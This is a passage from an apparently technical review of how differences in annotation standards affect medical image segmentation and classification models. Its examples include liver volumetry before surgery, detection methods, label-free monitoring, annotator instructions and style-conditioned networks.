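| Cirrhosis | 40% | 50% for any impaired liver | 40% |

For a healthy liver, the cyst rule would decide whether the patient passes under either of the 30% limits. The patient would pass either way under a 25% limit and fail either way with cirrhosis. At 28.0%, the surgeon might first block the branch of the portal vein that feeds the part to be removed, so that the remnant grows over the following weeks. If that figure is too low, the patient goes through an unnecessary procedure and a delay. At 32.3%, the operation could go ahead, with a higher risk of liver failure if that figure is too high. In the 2026 study, 26 of the 28 patients with the most severe complications from liver failure died.

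A cyst inside the remnant would be more dangerous. If 200 of the 420 ml were fluid, a mask that counts the cyst would still give 28.0%, but the remaining tissue would be 220 of 1,300 ml, or 16.9%.

The risk changes gradually rather than jumping at 30%. In the 2026 study, each additional 10 percentage points of remnant lowered the odds of severe complications from liver failure by nearly 40%. *Biliary Drainage and Complex Hepatobiliary Surgery in Biliary Tract Cancers* also treats the limits as approximate. Surgeons look at the scan themselves, and many also test liver function. They are unlikely to miss a 200 ml cyst, but a difference in how a mask treats vessels or the hilum is much harder to spot.

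A limit is valid only for the kind of measurement used to set it. *Liver hypertrophy techniques* cites a study by Narita and colleagues that recommended enlarging the liver remnant in patients who had received intensive chemotherapy if it was below 37.7% of the measured total volume or 43.6% of the estimated total volume. This 5.9-point difference is larger than the 4.3-point difference caused by the cyst. A hospital that replaces manual volumes with a model's volumes but keeps its old limit may therefore change its surgical policy without noticing.

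### A false change between two scans

Some decisions depend on how much something has changed since the last scan. If the labelling rule has also changed, the measured difference includes both changes. For example, before some liver operations, the team blocks a vein to make the remnant (the part of the liver that will be left after surgery) grow, then measures it again. According to *How to Integrate Surgery into the Multidisciplinary Treatment*, a review on bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, the two measurements are comparable when the team uses the same imaging method and segmentation protocol for both.

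Suppose the mask before the procedure counts the cyst and gives 28.0%. A few weeks later, an updated program leaves cysts out and gives 32.3%. The remnant hasn't grown, but the patient now appears to have crossed the limit. Under the old rule, the remnant would have had to grow by 15%, from 420 to 485 ml, to reach 32.3%.

Comparing the remnant's volume in millilitres would expose this error, because it is 420 ml both times, but would miss a new offset in the boundary. A program that draws the boundary 1 mm further out would add about 18 ml, or 4%, to an unchanged remnant. That is small beside the growth of 36% to 67% that *Liver hypertrophy techniques* reports after blocking both the portal and the hepatic veins. But the spherical lesion of 5 mm radius described earlier would seem to have grown by 73%, which could easily be mistaken for a worsening cancer.

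The MS trials avoided this problem within each trial, because the company labelled all the scans at the end with one process. A hospital that measures each patient as the scans arrive can't do that.

### Misleading test scores

A test can hide a mismatch between the training labels and the clinic's standard if the test labels share the training labels' style. Xie and colleagues trained their liver model on 170 patients at one hospital and tested it on 178 at another. The scanners and patients differed, so this was a real test of the model, but both hospitals' scans were labelled the same way. A radiologist outlined the liver and a more senior one checked the outlines, which included vessels inside the liver and left out the vena cava and the main trunk of the portal vein.

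The team simulated four operations for each of 146 patients. Of the 584 operations, 332 were allowed based on the model's volumes and 333 based on the manual volumes. This close agreement shows that the model reproduces those radiologists' measurements at another hospital, but not what would happen at a hospital that leaves the vessels out of its volumes. The patients also had only 1.9 ml of lesions on average, so the rule for cysts could hardly affect the result.

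A sound model can also look faulty when the test labels follow a different annotation style. The Relapsing A network has a Dice of 0.646 against the Primary B labels, and a reader with only that result might conclude that it performs poorly on primary progressive MS. Changing the style setting of the conditional network raises its Dice on Primary B from 0.667 to 0.744, so most of the apparent fault comes from the mismatch in style.

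In Chen and colleagues' breast results, the locally trained model matched the centre's former practice, which was based on an older radiotherapy technique. The vendor's model kept its outline away from the skin to suit a newer technique. Part of the vendor's low score therefore reflects an old label standard, and a hospital that chose by Dice alone could have picked a model suited to a technique it no longer used.

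Little evidence of this kind exists for livers. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained networks on one of two public CT collections, AMOS and TotalSegmentator, and tested them on both, after matching the patients' age and sex. On TotalSegmentator scans, liver Dice was 4.7% lower for the network trained on AMOS than for the one trained on TotalSegmentator. On AMOS scans, it was 0.4% higher for the network trained on TotalSegmentator than for the one trained on AMOS.

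If only the labelling style had differed, the two losses should have been similar, because Dice is the same whichever mask is the reference. The MS trials come close to this, with the Relapsing A network losing 0.096 on Primary B compared with that trial's own network, and the Primary B network losing 0.115 on Relapsing A. The uneven liver losses suggest that differences in images or patients played a large part, but the labels may also have differed, particularly since a measure of boundary error got worse in both directions.

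### When the output is a diagnosis

Labelling habits can also affect models that classify images. In *Mitigating annotation shift in cancer classification using single image generative models*, Buetas Arcas, Osuala and colleagues (2024) simulated this with 984 Portuguese mammograms showing breast lesions. They cropped each lesion with a tight box and with boxes two and three times as wide and high, as if annotators had followed different rules for the margin. A network then classified the patches as healthy, benign or malignant.

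The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for cancer. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant patch a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen non-malignant patch, so random scoring would give 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on tight boxes | Tested on triple-size boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Tight boxes | 0.948 | 0.709 |
| Double-size boxes | 0.840 | 0.893 |
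| Triple-size boxes | 0.677 | 0.928 |

On tight boxes, the network trained on triple-size boxes still had an overall accuracy of 0.865, compared with 0.929 for the matched network. Its accuracy stayed fairly high because most patches were healthy tissue, even though it separated cancer from the rest poorly. The AUCs are uncertain because each of the three test sets held only about 30 malignant patches.

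The meaning of the diagnosis did not change here, because it came from a biopsy. The box changed only the image that the network received, so an annotation habit caused a shift in the input images. A similar problem could arise with a liver program that outlines a lesion before classifying it.

In chest X-rays, the diagnosis itself can differ between datasets. For *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Cohen, Hashir and colleagues trained models on four large public datasets with more than 200,000 X-rays in total. Predictions of enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs transferred well between datasets. Predictions of "infiltration", a vague term for a hazy area in the lung, transferred so badly that they were inversely related to the labels across a US and a Spanish dataset.

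Cohen and colleagues conclude that the labels had shifted rather than the images, since a change in the images alone should not leave performance on more than half of the findings intact. That argument is open to doubt, because a change in the images could hide a faint haze, while an enlarged heart is easy to see on almost any X-ray. Their comparison of labels for the same images is more convincing. When other teams relabelled X-rays from the US dataset, the F1 score between the old and new labels was as low as 10% for pneumonia.

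They suggest reading a model's output as, for example, "NIH pneumonia", after the institution that published the dataset, rather than as pneumonia in general. They also advise against fine-tuning on a hospital's own data, because the model may only be adapting to local biases. Nichyporuk and colleagues instead recommend adapting to the local style. That makes sense for a lesion mask, which can have several defensible edges. But a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, so a better match with a hospital's labels could mean that the model has learned the hospital's mistakes.

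### Models in daily use

The scores above come from retrospective tests, in which researchers ran models on existing images and compared the output with labels. In the clinics that have published results from daily use, clinicians correct the masks before anyone relies on them. A mismatch between the clinic's standard and the training labels then shows up as editing work, or as a gradual change in what the clinicians accept.

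*Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* measured how much staff corrected the software's outlines of organs in the head and neck. The median edit was below 2 mm, but staff moved the lower end of the spinal cord outline by up to 80 mm. The guideline says to end the outline at a particular vertebra, with an extension for some patients, but some staff outlined the cord along the whole scan. The software's outline could therefore follow the guideline and still differ from the standard those staff used.

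Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, followed a Beijing cancer hospital as it introduced and then replaced its contouring software. They studied 50 rectal cancer patients from each of three periods. For patients treated before the software was introduced, they later ran it on the scans and compared its masks with the hand-drawn outlines. For the later periods, they compared its drafts with the corrected outlines that the hospital used for treatment.

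| Period | Software | Dice for nearby organs | Dice for the treatment region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2018 | None in use | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| May 2018 to November 2024 | First version | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| From December 2024 | Second version | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The first two rows both use the first version of the software, so for the organs, the clinicians' final outlines had moved towards the software's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the software guided the oncologists. The change for the treatment region was not statistically significant. The periods cover different patients, but their age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position were similar.

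The second version may have scored higher because it draws better outlines, because the oncologists had come to accept more of what the software draws, or both. Two senior oncologists who didn't know which version they were rating preferred its drafts, which supports the first explanation. In either case, the hospital's outlines may have changed in December 2024, and Dice can't show in which direction. Wang and colleagues also didn't calculate whether the new outlines changed the radiation dose that patients received.

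## Telling a changed label standard from changed images or patients

Dice also can't show why two sets of masks differ. Suppose a model trained at hospital A draws the edge of the liver 2 mm outside the edge in hospital B's masks. B's annotators may draw the edge 2 mm further in than A's do. Or both hospitals may follow the same rule, but B's scanner blurs the edge and the model draws it too far out. The score is the same in both cases, but the first calls for new labels and the second for better-matched images. A difference in patients, such as more people with scarred livers at B, could also lower the score.

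A software fault can look like any of these. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, predicted the stage of liver scarring from 460 MRI examinations on three scanners. One model, trained on two scanners and tested on the third, had an AUC of 0.171 for cirrhosis, so it usually ranked patients without cirrhosis above patients with it, as if the label's meaning had changed. The cause was a cropping error that left the liver region empty in 115 examinations and set most of their measurements to zero. On the two training scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the model learned to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. Fixing the error raised the AUC to 0.519.

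Comparing labels with patients' true state would show whether the labelling had changed, but that state is rarely known. Nobody can check a living patient's liver outline against the organ itself. Even biopsy, the reference standard for scarring, samples only a tiny part of the liver, and Pritha and colleagues note that biopsies from its two lobes often differ by at least one stage. Ianatchkova's thesis therefore relies on indirect signs of annotation shift.

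### Three comparisons between two hospitals

The framework combines three checks, each of which has an innocent explanation when taken alone.

1. Train a classifier to guess from an image which hospital it came from. If it does no better than chance on new images, a difference in scanners becomes a less likely explanation. If it does better, the scanners or the patients differ, since a new labelling rule leaves the images as they were.
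2. Compare how often each label occurs. If B labels more patients as diseased, it may have sicker patients or a more generous rule. Equal proportions don't exclude either, because the two effects can cancel.
3. Train one model at each hospital and test both models at both hospitals. Besides the usual scores, record whether each model's errors lie above or below the recorded labels.

With $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction, Ianatchkova summarises the direction of the errors as

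$$\text{net direction} = P(\hat{Y} > Y_{\text{label}}) - P(\hat{Y} < Y_{\text{label}}).$$

For a yes-or-no label, the measure is the share of patients the model calls positive minus the share the annotators called positive. When a model trained at A is tested at B (written A→B), its predictions estimate how many of B's patients A's annotators would have called positive. Both shares describe the same patients, so the comparison largely removes the effect of one site having sicker patients, which comparing the raw label proportions at A and B can't do.

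Suppose B has a lower threshold for a positive label than A, so milder cases count as positive. The A→B model then labels too few patients positive, giving a negative net direction, while the B→A model labels too many positive, giving a positive net direction. Opposite signs therefore suggest that the threshold has changed. Unfamiliar images can also reduce a model's accuracy, but the two models' errors need not then run in opposite directions.

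### A moved threshold in simulated data

Ianatchkova first tested this on simulated patients, 5,000 per hospital. Each patient has a hidden severity drawn from a standard normal distribution. The models receive a noisy measurement of that severity, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and a second, unrelated number. Hospital A labels patients positive if their severity is 0 or more. In the annotation-shift experiment, hospital B uses a threshold of −0.7. Other experiments change B's patients or measurements.

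The table gives the values that this design implies for models that learn the relations perfectly.

| What differs at B | Labelled positive at B | Accuracy in guessing the hospital | Net direction A→B | Net direction B→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold is −0.7 | 76% | 50% | −0.26 | +0.28 |
| Average severity is 0.7 higher | 76% | 62% | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Both of these | 92% | 62% | −0.18 | +0.33 |
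| Measurement reads 1 too low | 50% | 67% | −0.31 | +0.31 |

A lower threshold and sicker patients can raise the share of positive labels by the same amount, but net direction distinguishes them. When Ianatchkova varied B's threshold, net direction ranged from about −0.35 to 0.50, whereas it stayed near zero when the patients' average severity was varied. The thesis describes the model trained on A as over-predicting when B's threshold is −0.7, but that model has learned a threshold of 0, so it must under-predict there.

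The last row shows that a measurement that reads too low produces the same opposite signs even when nobody has changed a label. Only the accuracy in guessing the hospital reveals the measurement error, and at 67% it is not far above the 62% that sicker patients produce.

A difference between the images can also be harmless. In another simulation, Ianatchkova changed only the unrelated number, which made the hospitals easy to tell apart but barely affected the models' accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a real case in which the images from two outside hospitals both differed greatly from the original ones, but a tumour classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and by much less at the other.

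### The same test on hip X-rays

The second test used 6,724 hip X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study. Experts had graded each hip on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe arthritis). "Hospital A" counted grade 2 and above as arthritis, which made about 7% of hips positive. "Hospital B" had the same images with one change at a time.

When B counted grade 1 as arthritis too, a classifier could not tell the hospitals apart (accuracy 0.51). Net direction was −0.02 for A→B and +0.18 for B→A. The −0.02 looks like a weak signal because the A-trained model already over-called arthritis at its own hospital, where its net direction was +0.12. Relative to this baseline, the two figures moved by −0.14 and +0.06. Because the images were identical, the A-trained model called the same hips positive at both hospitals (about 19% of all hips), so the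 whole move of −0.14 reflects B's extra positive labels. Ianatchkova compares both figures with A's baseline, but the B-trained model should be compared with its own result at B.

The other changes gave different patterns:

- Removing 80% of the grade 0 hips from B made net direction small and similar in both directions. The classifier still performed near chance (0.53), so it missed a large change in patients.
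- Combining the new threshold with the missing healthy hips gave −0.24 and +0.09.
- Blurring B's images and lowering their contrast made the hospitals perfectly distinguishable (1.0), while net direction stayed positive both ways.

The new rule tripled the share of positive hips, so these results support the method for a large shift. Ianatchkova simulated both hospitals from one dataset and has yet to test the framework on hospitals that really differ.

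### From grades to masks

The thesis covers only grades, but net direction also works for masks. There it is the number of voxels wrongly included minus the number wrongly left out, divided by the number of voxels in the scan. The numerator equals the difference in mask size. Dividing by the whole scan makes the result tiny, since an extra 64 ml of liver in a 72-litre scan gives 0.0009. Dividing by the size of the reference mask instead gives the signed relative volume difference (RVD) defined earlier.

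If B draws the boundary of the ball-shaped liver 1 mm farther out than A, a model that copies A gives volumes 4.1% too small at B, and a model that copies B gives volumes 4.3% too large at A. Dice is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference. The MS trials described earlier would suit this analysis well, but the published comparison of them uses Dice.

Differences in volume can cancel. If B includes 20 ml of the vena cava that A leaves out but cuts 20 ml more out of the hilum, the RVD is zero, but the signed surface distance shows both differences. It measures how far the model's surface lies from each point on the reference surface, counting outward as positive and inward as negative. The average over the whole surface gives the typical offset in millimetres. Averages by region show whether the offset runs all the way round, as a display setting might cause,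 or is confined to the hilum, as a different rule would cause. Cysts and vessels inside the organ are better handled as yes-or-no labels, by measuring the share of their volume that each mask includes.

The within-hospital baseline also matters for masks, because the Dice loss can bias a network's volumes even at its own hospital. Anyone interpreting the signs should first subtract the A→A and B→B results.

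### Where the pattern misleads

Opposite signs appear only when one hospital consistently labels higher or wider than the other. If B's annotators become careless and err in both directions, performance falls but the net signed difference may stay near zero. The same can happen if B raises some grades and lowers others.

Differences in patients can also hide a small shift in the labeling threshold or look like one. In the simulations, the pattern produced by a moved threshold was still visible when the threshold had moved far enough. When A and B used nearly the same threshold, the difference in patients could affect the result more than the difference in thresholds.

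A scanner that changes how disease looks is the hardest case. In the earlier example, scanner B blurs a 10 mm lesion into a 12 mm patch, and a radiologist who knows this still draws 10 mm. A model trained at A would draw 12 mm at B and overestimate the volume by 73%. A model trained at B would draw 10 mm for a real 12 mm lesion at A and underestimate the volume by 42%. The errors have opposite signs even though the radiologist labels the same lesion the same way at both hospitals. Ianatchkova concludes that images and labels alone can't identify annotation shift here if every correction that removes the scanner's effect also removes signs of disease.

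That matters because real scanners are usually easy to tell apart. Pritha and colleagues could identify the scanner from every set of image features they tried, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998. Standard methods for making the features more alike left the AUC of the hand-designed features at 0.999 or higher. Across 13 sets of features, how easily the scanner could be identified did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner. Between two real hospitals, the classifier will therefore nearly always find a difference, and its result will be of little use for judging whether the difference matters. The framework is probably more useful within one hospital, before and after a suspected change in labelling, if the scanner has stayed the same.

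Gordaliza and colleagues, whose results on MS lesions came up earlier, try to divide a drop in score between the causes. They train classifiers to tell the two settings apart, first by the images and then by the masks that go with them. They use the classifiers' outputs to weight the training cases and estimate what the score would be if only the labelling or only the scanning had changed. Since the effect of one change can depend on the other, the method averages each change's effect over both orders in which the changes could be applied. If new labelling alone lowers Dice by 6 points, new scanning alone by 4, and both together by 8, then labelling accounts for the average of 6 and 8 − 4, which is 5, and scanning accounts for 3.

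The method needs a correct causal diagram, enough cases to train the classifiers, and labelling habits that stay constant within each setting. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the method attributed part of the drop between annotators to scanning because the annotators had labelled different cases or their labelling habits had drifted over time.

### Labelling the same scans again

A more direct test is to have the clinic's own annotators relabel scans from the training set under the deployed standard. The same precautions apply as for hidden repeats, and any draft they start from should be the same kind the original annotators used.

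The number of scans depends on the smallest offset worth detecting, $\delta$, and on $\sigma_d$, the standard deviation of the differences between old and new volumes. For an 80% chance of detecting the offset at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Estimating $\sigma_d$ from the same sample requires about two more scans. The table gives the totals for a volume offset of 3%, or 45 ml for a 1,500 ml liver.

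| Spread of the differences ($\sigma_d$) | Scans to relabel |
|---|---|
| 3% | 10 |
| 4% | 16 |
| 6% | 34 |
| 8% | 58 |
| 10% | 90 |

The spread has to be assumed or measured in a pilot. In the Dresden experiment described earlier, the volume errors of people drawing livers by hand differed by 2.75% on average, which suggests a spread of at least 3% to 4%. At 4%, the test would take one annotator about eight hours at half an hour per scan. Scarred livers or thick slices could easily increase the spread, and doubling it roughly quadruples the annotation time.

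More scans can't compensate for too few annotators. Suppose individuals at the clinic differ from its average style by 2%. If one person relabels all 16 scans, the standard error for the clinic's offset is about 2.2%, and a real 3% shift would be hard to distinguish from that person's own habits. If four people relabel four scans each, the standard error falls to 1.4%.

A random sample can also miss a labelling rule that applies to only a few patients. If 5% of the training patients have a large cyst, there is a 44% chance that 16 random scans contain none. Teams should therefore deliberately include some scans with cysts, distorted hilums and visible tumours, and analyse them separately. A non-significant result does not show that the two standards agree. Showing that any offset is below 3% takes about a tenth more scans than the table gives, even if the true offset is zero.

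### Inconsistent labels within one dataset

Most datasets have only one mask per scan, so nobody can compare annotators directly. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* uses the fact that short stretches of blood vessel look much alike in different patients. The method cuts about 3 million small cross-sections from 1,000 CT scans of the heart's arteries and finds pairs that are visually indistinguishable. Their masks should then match too. For a pair $i$ and $j$, the score is

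$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mu - d_{ij}}{\sigma}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the disagreement between the two masks, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement among equally similar pairs. A cross-section's final score is the median over all its near-twins, and a strongly negative score marks a suspicious label. A reviewer can look at the flagged cross-section next to its twins and judge which mask is wrong.

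Scores below −3 occurred in 0.44% of cross-sections where the vessel ran along one of the scan's axes and in 2.24% where it ran most obliquely, 5.1 times as often. The paper attributes this to slice-by-slice drawing, because an oblique vessel appears in each slice as a stretched ellipse with blurred ends. Giving suspicious regions less weight in training raised Dice on the vessels' cross-sections from 0.801 to 0.815 but hardly changed overall Dice. The method misses an inconsistency if one member of a matching pair is rotated or slightly brighter than the other, because it then fails to match them.

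The approach is much better at finding lapses than competing styles. If everyone draws too wide, the paired masks agree and no pair stands out. If 40% of the labels follow one style and 60% another, nearly half of all pairs disagree, so a clashing pair is normal and scores only about −1. Under this simple all-or-nothing model, a style must account for less than about 5% of the labels to score below −3. A team that knows the labelling dates could instead look for a change in style by checking whether the later mask in each pair is usually the larger one. The paper tested only heart arteries. In the liver, the approach might work for the portal and hepatic veins, but it is unclear whether stretches of the outer surface look alike often enough.

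### What monitoring can see without fresh labels

Once a model is in use, a hospital keeps collecting scans but rarely collects independent masks. Monitoring software therefore mostly tracks the scans and the model's outputs, neither of which changes when only the label standard does. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that identifying concept shift inherently requires labelled data, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that label-free detectors miss concept drift when the input data stay the same.

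In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans. The monitors tracked the input data, the model's scores, and two measures of its confidence. Changing the labels but not the inputs left all four readings exactly the same, because none of the monitors uses labels. A clinic's dashboard can miss a changed label standard for the same reason.

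More sophisticated monitors also miss a changed label standard. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with many slightly varied versions of itself and raises an alarm when they disagree more than they did on familiar data. With 50 images, this caught a harmful change between hospitals in tumour slides 99% of the time. But if the clinic starts leaving vessels out of its liver masks, the model and its variants receive the same scans and disagree no more than before. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues would also miss this change, although it correctly identified changes in disease prevalence 95% of the time with 1,000 images.

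Hospitals that do monitor their models mostly look for other faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 programs in clinical use at the Mayo Clinic, including one that measures liver and spleen volumes on CT. Staff track crashes daily and check usage, scanner settings and patient characteristics weekly. Through these checks they found, for example, that one program had stopped receiving scans after someone renamed the scan type. For three segmentation programs, the team also keeps the masks after people have corrected them.

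Such corrected masks could reveal a changed standard, but they would show only part of the change. In the bladder experiment described earlier, physicians left about 70% of a draft's error uncorrected. If physicians did the same here, a 3% difference between the draft and the clinic's standard would show up as 0.9%, and detecting it would take about eleven times as many scans as it would with masks drawn from scratch.

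Counting how often clinicians accept the output is even less reliable. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had readers at two NHS trusts accept or reject AI findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. They interpret the rise as possible automation bias, a growing tendency to trust the software. A dashboard that treats acceptance as correctness would have recorded it as an improvement. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

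Independent labels are therefore necessary, but a small sample can be enough. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changed diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software calls normal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal tests that compare images and labels together before and after deployment. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. For liver masks, annotators would have to outline the sampled scans from scratch instead of correcting the model's drafts.

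## Keeping training labels and the deployed standard aligned

A team can address a mismatch in labeling standards before or during annotation, in the model, or at the hospital that uses it. Acting early usually takes less work. Writing down whether the vena cava counts as liver takes minutes at the start of a project, but changing the answer later can mean correcting thousands of masks.

### Instructions and example images

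The written protocol in Lausanne brought two liver annotators into closer agreement, but a comparison of two people can't show which kind of instruction works. Two larger experiments by one group each compared three versions of the instructions for outlining surgical instruments in video frames of keyhole bowel surgery. The first was published in 2023, and *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) describes the second.

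| Version | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Typical cases |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Also rare cases and counter-examples |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | Also marked-up example images |

In the first experiment, 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each received one version. The five providers each outlined the same 234 frames four times per version, producing 14,040 annotated images.

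The longer text made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, such as a missed instrument, by a median of 34% across the five providers compared with the longer text alone. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the minimal text. But once an annotator had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the Dice score of its outline.

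For liver masks, this suggests that example images would help most with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hilum belongs in the mask. They may help less with an annotator who always draws the boundary 1 mm too far out, a habit that a fixed display setting addresses more directly.

The second experiment tested whether reviewing the finished masks improves them much. Annotation companies usually have an experienced worker review and correct each mask before delivery, and the group collected 57,648 masks from before and after this step. With either of the longer instructions, the review left the median Dice unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained. The reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so they had no better standard for correcting the masks. Rädsch and colleagues conclude that spending money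 on better instructions improves labels more than spending it on this kind of review.

Surgical instruments have hard edges, and outlining them takes no medical training. A radiologist who reviews liver masks can recognise a missed lesion, so review may well be more useful for liver masks than for instruments. The fixed order of the three versions is a smaller weakness, because each version went to different annotators.

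Published labelling instructions also help people who use a dataset later. In 2023, the group examined competitions registered in 2020 and 2021 with MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing. Of the tasks that could have published labelling instructions, 76% reported none. A hospital that adopts a model trained on such data can't compare the written labelling rules with its own and has to infer them from the masks, as with LiTS and CHAOS.

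### Checking annotators while they work

Cancer drug trials routinely check scan readings by having two radiologists judge each patient's scans independently, without knowing the treatment. If they disagree, a third radiologist, the adjudicator, chooses one of the two readings. *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues, 2021) analysed six such trials with 17 radiologists and 1,833 patients. The radiologists followed RECIST 1.1, a set of rules that uses the size of a few chosen lesions and whether new ones have appeared to classify a cancer as shrinking, stable or growing.

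The two readers disagreed at 34.3% of the 10,684 time points, and at least once for 59.2% of the patients. With about six time points per patient, randomly spread disagreements would have affected roughly 90% of patients, so they must have been concentrated in certain patients. One likely reason is that readers who choose different lesions on the first scan go on measuring different lesions for the rest of the trial.

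Beaumont and colleagues derive two warning limits from these data:

- For a trial, the alarm goes off if the readers disagree about the date on which the cancer progressed in more than 50% of patients, once they have read at least 50. The average in the six trials was 32.9%.
- For a reader, it goes off if the adjudicator sides with that person in fewer than 25% of at least 25 disputed cases. Ten readers had enough disputed cases to assess, and their rates ranged from 27.7% to 77.8%.

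The reader with the lowest rate would therefore have narrowly avoided triggering the alarm. A low rate also doesn't prove that a reader is wrong. The adjudicators classed 74.2% of the disputes as medically justifiable differences and the rest as errors, so a reader can lose many disputes by having a different style from the adjudicator. The limits also don't detect two readers who drift in the same direction, because those readers keep agreeing with each other. Most of the study's authors work for the company whose software all six trials used.

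A team labelling livers could copy this design but track signed volume differences, which show whose outlines are larger. Suppose five annotators outline 1,000 livers, and 100 of those go to two people each, with changing partners, so that each annotator appears in about 40 pairs. If the random error is 40 ml per mask, the checks would usually reveal an annotator who differs from the others by about 25 ml. The second outlines would take 50 hours, or 10 hours per person. To find a shift that the whole team shares, the team would still have to hide old cases among the new ones.

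*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) presents a model that estimates each annotator's bias and random variation as separate parameters. A project with a fixed budget could use these estimates to decide whether to retrain annotators who draw contours too wide or collect more labels from inconsistent ones. The model gives each annotator a single offset, so it can't yet describe someone who draws too wide only at the hilum.

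### Recording where each label came from

These checks depend on knowing who made which mask, and how. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) uses such records. For each of the 5,111 skin lesion masks in its IMA++ collection, they list which of 15 annotators made the mask, whether the reviewer was an expert or a novice, and whether the annotator traced the outline by hand, used a semi-automatic tool or accepted a program's mask.

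Two masks of the same lesion tended to agree more if they were made with the same kind of tool, or by people with the same skill level. Some of the tool's effect may come from the annotators, because each probably kept to one tool. Abhishek and colleagues also trained networks to predict from the photograph alone how well annotators would agree. The best network had an average error of 0.108 in Dice, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the agreement scores. A team could use such predictions to decide which scans need a second annotator, although the networks would predict high agreement on images where everyone makes the same mistake.

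For liver masks, the following records would answer most of the questions in the earlier sections.

| Record for each mask | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| A code for the annotator and the centre | Estimating personal and local offsets |
| Date and order of labelling | Looking for drift |
| Drafting program, its version and the original draft | Finding a jump after a software update, and measuring how much people changed |
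| Version of the instructions | Separating labels made before and after a new rule |
| Display setting | Explaining a difference at blurred edges |
| Each person's mask before merging | Building the consensus again by another rule |

The drafting program needs its own entry because it can carry over the annotation style of an older dataset. In *TriALS*, for example, the program that drafted the lesion masks was trained on LiTS and a few local cases. Annotators corrected the drafts, but LiTS conventions may remain wherever they saw no need for changes.

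### Models with a style setting

If the records identify the annotators, one network can learn several styles. The simplest design has shared layers that process the scan and a separate final layer for each annotator. Another option is conditional normalisation, which worked well on the MS trials. Two systems from 2025 go further: one accepts a description in words, and the other produces both a consensus and individual versions.

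Elgebaly, Delopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *ProSona*, let the user ask for a "conservative" or an "inclusive" mask. They first train a network that can draw many plausible masks for one image. A code of six numbers, called $z$, determines which mask it draws. A second step translates the user's words into a point $z_{\text{text}}$ in the same six-dimensional space. For each image, the system draws ten random codes $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ and mixes them, giving more weight to those that match the text:

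$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k z_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{z_{\text{text}}\cdot z_k}{\sqrt{6}}$$

The network then draws the mask for the mixed code. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the mixed code always lies between codes that the network already treats as plausible. Changing the prompt from "small nodule only" to "include subtle regions" makes the mask grow gradually.

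*DiffOSeg* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a mask in 250 small steps guided by the image. Different starting noise can lead to different masks. In the first stage of training, each example combines the masks of a randomly chosen subset of experts, from one to all of them, so the model learns the range of opinions. The second stage continues training with one expert's mask at a time and gives the model that expert's identity, so the user can later request a particular expert's version.

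Both teams compared their systems with D-Persona, an earlier model that also learns a range of masks and then individual styles. The table gives the average Dice against each expert's own masks.

| System | Lung nodules, CT | Throat cancer, MRI | Prostate, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Persona | 89.17% | 76.19% | 86.96% |
| ProSona | 90.26% | not tested | 87.03% |
| DiffOSeg | 90.99% | 76.88% | not tested |

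The lung results are weaker evidence than they look. LIDC-IDRI, the lung dataset, has four masks per nodule but doesn't identify individual radiologists across patients. A reviewer of the DiffOSeg paper objected that "Annotator A1" could be a different person in each scan. Zhang and colleagues replied that they had simulated the experts by ranking the four masks by area, as earlier work had done. ProSona orders them the same way.

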